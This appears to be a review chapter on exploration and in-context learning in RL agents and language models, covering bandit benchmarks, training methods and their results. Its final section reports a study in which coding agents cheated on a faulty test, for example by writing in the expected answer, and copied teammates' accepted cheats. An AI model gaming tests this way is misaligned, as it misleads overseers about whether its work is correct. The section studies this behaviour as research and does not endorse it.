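Systems based on RL² are trained to maximise reward over all the time they spend in each task, so training can favour an action for the information it brings. The best-known large example is AdA, which DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. AdA acts in a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. It receives camera images and a description of its goal, but some of the rules may be hidden. For example, a hidden rule may turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come near each other. If the goal requires the purple cube, the agent has to find out by trial which objects combine, and a wrong combination can destroy something it needs.

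In training, AdA gets one to six attempts at each task, and each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. As in RL², its memory carries over between attempts. Most randomly drawn tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the training program compares AdA with a player that does nothing, discards unsuitable tasks, and returns more often to those where it estimates that AdA still misses out on the most reward.

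On held-out tasks written by hand, AdA took minutes to try out the hidden rules, find a solution and refine it, without any change to its weights. Trained human players took about as long. Networks that use attention over past experience could adapt in these tasks, but a plain recurrent network could not.

This is stronger evidence of exploration than anything in Vintix II's results. But AdA's test tasks all take place in the world it trained in, with the same kinds of objects, controls and camera view. AdA also needed billions of actions in its training tasks, while Vintix II learned from stored records. No experiment has compared the two approaches on the same tasks. *Vintix II* leaves *AMAGO-2* (2024), another transformer trained on reward, out of its comparisons because that system learns through interaction. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same simulators and compare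 their first few episodes in new tasks.

More recent work uses rewards to train language models. Text can describe any task, so these models need no separate encoder for each domain, and researchers can test them in new kinds of environment. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a model over several episodes of games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests it on other games, such as Mastermind and mazes. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trains a model with eight billion parameters on sequences of related tasks. The model improved on harder versions of its training tasks and, to "a certain degree", in text domains it had not trained on.

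### From simulators to practice

Vintix, Vintix II, REGENT and LDM-v0 all trained and acted in simulators, and their papers report no trial with a real robot, building or business. Polubarov and colleagues restrict their model to the simulations they tested and warn that a version adapted to real use would not be guaranteed to behave safely. *Vintix II* says that the fixed input formats limit practical use.

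CityLearn is the closest to a real application, since its simulations use a year of electricity data from five real houses in Fontana, California. To manage another group of houses, the model would need observations in a format it was trained on. For tasks like those it failed to explore, it would also need demonstrations from someone who had already solved the problem. In a real building, its mistakes while exploring would also cost the residents money or make them less comfortable.

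## Language models tested as decision makers

A general-purpose language model such as GPT-4 is also a transformer that can choose actions from a growing record while its weights stay fixed. To test it on a bandit problem, researchers describe the arms in words, list the payouts so far and ask which arm to pull next. Lee and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because GPT-4's developers did not train it to name the best arm in thousands of simulated bandits, but we can still make some predictions from how they did train it.

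### What the training predicts

Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, minimises

$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

over a very large collection of texts, where $w_t$ is the next word or piece of a word. Like DPT's training, this is supervised learning over many implicit tasks. A text may be a recipe, a lab notebook or the record of a card game, and the model can predict it well only by working out from the opening what it is reading. The argument from label shares holds too. The ideal model gives each continuation the share it has among all texts that begin the same way.

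DPT is trained to predict the best action in the hidden task, whereas a language model is trained to predict whatever the author wrote next. In Lin, Bai and Mei's framework, the author is the expert, so the ideal model averages over the authors who could have written the text so far and acts as they would. This resembles algorithm distillation, except that the authors need not be improving at any task.

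In the two-task bandit, a model that predicts text about mostly greedy players explores less than the ideal DPT. Suppose four in five of the players in such texts always pull the arm that looks better, and the fifth uses Thompson sampling. After arm 1 fails, the ideal DPT assigns a probability of 0.25 to pulling it again, but the ideal text predictor assigns only 0.05. If the model then pulls arm 2, that choice becomes part of the text and raises the probability that the player is greedy from 80 to 84 percent, which makes further greedy choices more likely.

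Text also gives names to the arms, which are only numbered in DPT. In ordinary writing, fields described as productive usually yield more than fields described as arid, so a model trained on text should start with expectations that depend on the names.

After pretraining, developers train the model further by reinforcement learning, for example on whether people prefer its answers or whether its code passes tests. This is closer than pretraining to methods such as RL², which train a model to maximise return. But it favours exploration only if the reward covers a series of attempts, in which information from early attempts can improve later ones, rather than a single answer.

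Whether exploration is worthwhile also depends on the length of the run. Suppose ten test pulls of a doubtful arm lose 2 in reward on average and have a 2 percent chance of revealing that the arm is better by 1 per pull. With 50 pulls left, the average gain over the remaining 40 is 0.8, less than the 2 lost. With 300 left, the average gain is 5.8. A model trained on runs of 50 should learn to give up on such arms, and may still do so in longer runs.

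### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models explore without being trained to. Their main task was a five-armed bandit in which the best arm gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. They gave it to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with dozens of combinations of prompts and settings, mostly for 100 rounds and in 10 or 20 runs each.

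The usual failure was to abandon the best arm. In more than 60 percent of its 500-round runs with a plain prompt, GPT-4 never returned to that arm after the opening rounds. When the prompt asked for a probability for each arm instead of a choice, GPT-4 kept pulling all the arms about equally often. Unlike DPT's loss, which trains such probabilities directly, text prediction does not directly train the numbers a model writes in its answer.

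GPT-4 avoided both failures in one setup, where it was given a hint to explore, told to reason step by step, and shown each arm's pull count and average payout, computed by an outside program, instead of the raw record. Over 40 runs of 200 rounds, it failed to pull the best arm at all in the second half of only 3 percent of runs. This happened in 12 percent of runs with the raw record and an otherwise identical prompt, and in 47 percent with a rule that always pulls the arm with the best average. Counts and averages are all the evidence a player needs here, so GPT-4 had some trouble extracting them from the raw record, which DPT learns to do in training.

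The successful combination earned a median reward of 0.54, less than the 0.65 with the raw record, 0.60 for the greedy rule and 0.70 for UCB. On this scale, 0 means always pulling a worse arm and 1 means always pulling the best. Krishnamurthy and colleagues still count it as the success, because a run that permanently stops pulling the best arm cannot recover. That is reasonable for long games, but 200 rounds were too few for the advantage to appear in the reward.

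Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 on bandits with three and five arms. Regret fell when the prompt told the model to find out which arm was best rather than to pull the best arm. With two arms, GPT-4 did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling when the success probabilities differed by at least 0.4, but not when they differed by 0.2. In a 5 by 5 grid with a hidden reward, similar to a small Dark Room, the models often returned to squares they had already searched. Telling them to consult the list of visited squares helped only partly.

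Such failures could come from poor beliefs or from poor use of good ones. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested only the beliefs in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They gave Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models the results of 50 coin tosses and had each model continue the series many times. If a model were Bayesian, its average prediction would not drift as it extended the series. Researchers later tested DPT for the same condition.

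Most of the models passed over 25 further tosses, although GPT-4 failed with two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent over 100 tosses. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Uncertainty also shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as they observed more tosses. Falck and colleagues conclude that these models do not learn from their context in a Bayesian way.

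Long continuations are a harsh test, since a model with a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step will go wrong in 22 percent of continuations within 25 steps and in 63 percent within 100. Falck and colleagues discuss this problem, so they kept most continuations short and removed outliers. Their results still concern predictions by models from 2023 and earlier, and a model that predicts payouts badly can still choose good arms.

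### Names that outweigh payouts

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how the names of bandit arms affect Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The three arms gave average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, with no noise in the main comparison. Their names were random strings, ranks ("Highest", "Intermediate", "Lowest") or descriptions that require some knowledge of the world. In the misleading version, the names of the best and worst arms were swapped.

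The table shows regret on a clothes recommendation task, where 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst.

| Player | Random names | Helpful ranks | Misleading ranks | Misleading descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| UCB1, which ignores names | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

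UCB1 is the standard form of UCB, and its score of 0.15 is expected in a game of ten pulls. It tries each arm once, which loses 75 of the 500 that the worst possible play would lose, and then stays with the best arm, which is all that good play in this task requires. Qwen and OLMo beat UCB1 when the ranks were true because they didn't try every arm first, and for the same reason they came close to the worst possible score when the ranks were false.

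Skipping the test is sometimes right. After a first pull of "Highest", trying "Lowest" once loses 50 if the names are true and gains 450 over the remaining nine pulls if they are swapped. A player who is more than 90 percent sure of the names should not check. In a game of 300 pulls, the player would have to be 99.7 percent sure. The models behave as one would expect if they had learned a strong prior from text, and they fail in the same way as an exact Bayesian whose prior nearly excludes the true task.

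Warning the models in the prompt that names might mislead had the same effect as a weaker prior. It usually lowered regret when the names were false and raised it when they were true, though the size of the change varied widely. The models also explored more when the arms paid −25, −50 and −75, even though the differences between arms were unchanged, possibly because a first payout of 75, unlike a negative one, looks good on most scales that people use.

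When the names were random strings, Qwen and Gemini explored about as well as UCB1, so both models can explore. Gemini was hard to mislead except with descriptions of clothes, where it also had to consider a customer's preferences and the climate. Austin and colleagues suspect that Gemini relies more on names as tasks get harder. They ran each condition only ten times, which is enough to support the largest differences in the table but not the small ones.

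### Sixty measurements among 160,000 candidates

A bandit's arms can all be listed in the prompt, and DPT's output layer assigns a probability to every possible action, but in a larger search a language model has to generate the options itself. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) built a simulated laboratory with 160,000 candidate proteins, each written as four letters. Only 7 percent of the candidates work, and the simulator rejects orders for the rest. An agent has 15 rounds of four measurements, after which it names one candidate. Each reading has an error of about 7 percent, so a high reading may be luck, and the agent must divide its budget between new candidates and repeat measurements.

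The October 2026 study tested five models, the newest being GPT-6.1 Sol. They had no tools, and their only memory was the record in the prompt. The table compares them with a simple program that tries one-letter changes to its best candidate and repeats the best one a fixed number of times per round. "Repeats" is the share of measurements spent on candidates the agent had already ordered. The best possible pick scores 8.76 in both settings.

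| Player | Repeats, artificial data | Final pick | Repeats, real protein GB1 | Final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple program | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On the artificial data, every model did worse than the program, but not by much. Measured from the starting candidate, which was worth 6.87, the models achieved 75 to 89 percent of the program's improvement. Karim and Keon also chose the program's number of repeats for each data set after the fact, an advantage the models didn't have. On GB1 the differences were far larger. GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the program, though that lead is uncertain, and two models hardly improved at all because they tested an average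 of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per campaign.

Noise does not explain all the repeating. When Karim and Keon made every reading exact, so that repeating one could add no information, the three models with the most repeats still used from half to nearly all of their measurements on repeats. Giving the models a running summary of their readings changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. Giving them a list of untried candidates lowered the share in all three. On GB1, the list also brought Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek most of the way up to the program's level, so their main difficulty was proposing new candidates that work.

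Gemini 3.1 Pro was too greedy, as GPT-4 was in the bandit tests. It searched about as well as the program, but then often picked a candidate it had measured only once. Replacing its last round with repeat measurements of its leading candidates recovered only about a quarter of the loss from its wrong choices.

### Where a language model is worth its cost

The expectations that misled Qwen and OLMo can help when rewards depend on what a text means. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with classical algorithms on contextual bandits, in which the player sees a description of the situation before each choice. The language model either picked the arm itself or predicted each arm's reward several times, after which a UCB rule chose the arm with the highest sum of the average and spread of its predictions.

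In a simulated film recommender whose rewards depended on features of the text, the best version of the second method predicted the rewards of all the films in a single prompt and had a regret of 2.6. The regret was 10.2 for LinUCB, 11.5 for a language model that picked films directly, and 27.6 for random choice. When the second method asked about one film at a time, its regret was 17.2, so a classical exploration rule was not enough by itself.

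When the reward was a linear function of numbers, LinUCB had a regret of 37 and the language model that picked directly had 190. On one non-linear numerical reward, picking directly had a regret of 347, worse than the 297 for random choice. For sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, LinUCB matched or beat the language models at a fraction of the cost. It read each message as an embedding, a list of numbers that another network computes from the text. Berdica and colleagues therefore recommend trying LinUCB on embeddings first, unless the reward clearly requires judging what a text means. Both language models are small and from 2024, so larger ones might change when LinUCB is the better choice.

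### Training language models to explore

DPT's method also suggests a remedy, training language models on decisions. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits of 50 rounds. The prompt gave each arm's pull count and average payout. They trained one model by supervised learning on 32,000 worked UCB calculations, and others by reinforcement learning. The reward for reinforcement learning was either the payouts themselves, a score based on the arms' true means, or a point for each choice that matched UCB's.

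The table shows the larger model's results in 64 test games of 300 rounds, six times as long as in training.

| Player | Average reward | Pulled the best arm | Pulled the arm with the best average so far | Games in which the best arm was missing after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0 |
| Supervised on UCB | 1.05 | 81% | 96% | 4 |
| Rewarded by payouts | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 3 |
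| Rewarded by true means | 1.01 | 81% | 96% | 4 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 6 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 3 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 79% | 85% | 0 |
| Always greedy | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 16 |

The untrained model explored too much, and every kind of training made it greedier and raised its reward. Chen and colleagues warn that training also raises the risk of permanently abandoning the best arm. The risk is clearly higher than for the untrained model, but the trained model that abandoned the best arm most often did so in only three more games than its teacher, UCB, which is weak evidence of a higher risk.

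The model's written reasoning is more informative. In 98 percent of its explanations, the model rewarded for matching UCB used an altered formula. UCB adds $0.5\sqrt{\log t / N_a}$ to an arm's average, where $t$ is the round and $N_a$ the number of pulls of that arm. The model's version was

$$0.5\sqrt{\log(N_a + 1)/N_a}.$$

The model's formula leaves out $t$, so the bonus of a neglected arm never grows. If one arm paid 0 on its only pull, and another has received nearly all the other pulls and averages 1, UCB's bonus for the neglected arm reaches 1.12 by round 150, which is enough for UCB to try it again. Under the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.42. The best arm can be neglected this way, since an arm with a true mean of 1.2 pays less than 0 on its first pull 12 percent of the time. The model did not follow its formula exactly, but when it deviated, it chose the greedy arm more than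 86 percent of the time.

The training data help explain this. Training covered only the first 50 rounds, and in those rounds UCB itself pulled the arm with the best average 83 percent of the time. A model trained to imitate UCB can therefore match most of its choices without learning when to explore.

The 3-billion-parameter model learned with UCB as a teacher, but not from rewards based on the arms' true means. A teacher also helped Duan and colleagues' network on 50-armed bandits.

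### How far the training carries over

The trained 7-billion-parameter models remained competitive when Chen and colleagues swapped normally distributed payouts for payouts of 0 and 1, or the reverse. The exception was a supervised model trained only on payouts of 0 and 1, which made arithmetic mistakes with negative numbers and then often ignored its own results. The model rewarded for matching UCB handled these changes more consistently than those rewarded by payouts or true means. Chen and colleagues cite two earlier studies. *EVOLvE* (2024) found that supervised training on expert play carried over to other payout distributions within the same class of bandit, and *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that reward training helped less than supervised training on familiar tasks.

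This kind of transfer is modest, because counts and averages are still the right summary when the shape of the payouts changes. A harder test changes the kind of evidence the agent has to look for. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* and the 2026 work on multi-episode games and sequences of related tasks tested language models on unfamiliar text-based tasks and reported gains. But a higher score can come from better exploration, better reasoning about the evidence, or both. Counting how often an agent makes an informative move, or abandons an option it has barely tried, would help distinguish them.

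### Behaviour that changes without new weights

A model that adapts to its context can behave differently in use than in a safety test, even if its weights have not changed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured one such change. Coding agents received problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Agents were instructed not to treat test inputs specially and to report any task they could not complete. An agent was counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing in the expected answer.

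When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Both imitation and learning from reward predict this result. A model trained to continue text should continue a record of cheating with more cheating, and so should a model that learns from outcomes, because in the record honest programs fail and cheats pass. Experiments that changed only the outcome help distinguish the two explanations. When one added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. Outcomes therefore matter, but 68 percent is still far above the rate for agents working alone, which points to imitation.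 However, the record still contained a working method for passing the test, so agents might also have copied it because they expected to escape the audit.

In networks of 256 agents without labels, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. This again looks like imitation, or at least like agents adopting a method that another agent has found.

Imitation cannot explain two other results, because the agents had no cheat to copy. When the record showed six honest teammates whose programs had failed, 14 percent of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Among agents working alone with no record, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and did not see this sentence. The first result fits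 learning from other agents' failures. The second seems to come from how the model interprets its instructions, since those agents had no history to learn from. Vaid suggests that agents take acceptance as permission, and also considers it possible that the record mainly supplies a method.

Several of these causes probably operate together. None of the experiments isolates learning from the agent's own rewards. A direct test would give an agent two equally familiar ways of doing a task, demonstrate neither, and reward only one, chosen at random. If the agent learns from reward, it should come to prefer the rewarded way, and switch when the other is rewarded instead.

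Learning from context does not always lead a model to copy accepted cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The context can also discourage cheating. When a record without labels contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 when one honest teammate had posted a warning, and to 2 after two warnings. Most of the 20,111 agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and all worked on programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages may not hold for other models or tasks.

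The change also depended largely on the earlier conversation staying in context. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 percent if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if it had not. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the effect, which it would not have done if the habit were stored in the weights. Safety tests therefore need to give a model the kinds of records it will accumulate in use, including other agents' mistakes and the labels that automatic checks attach to them.
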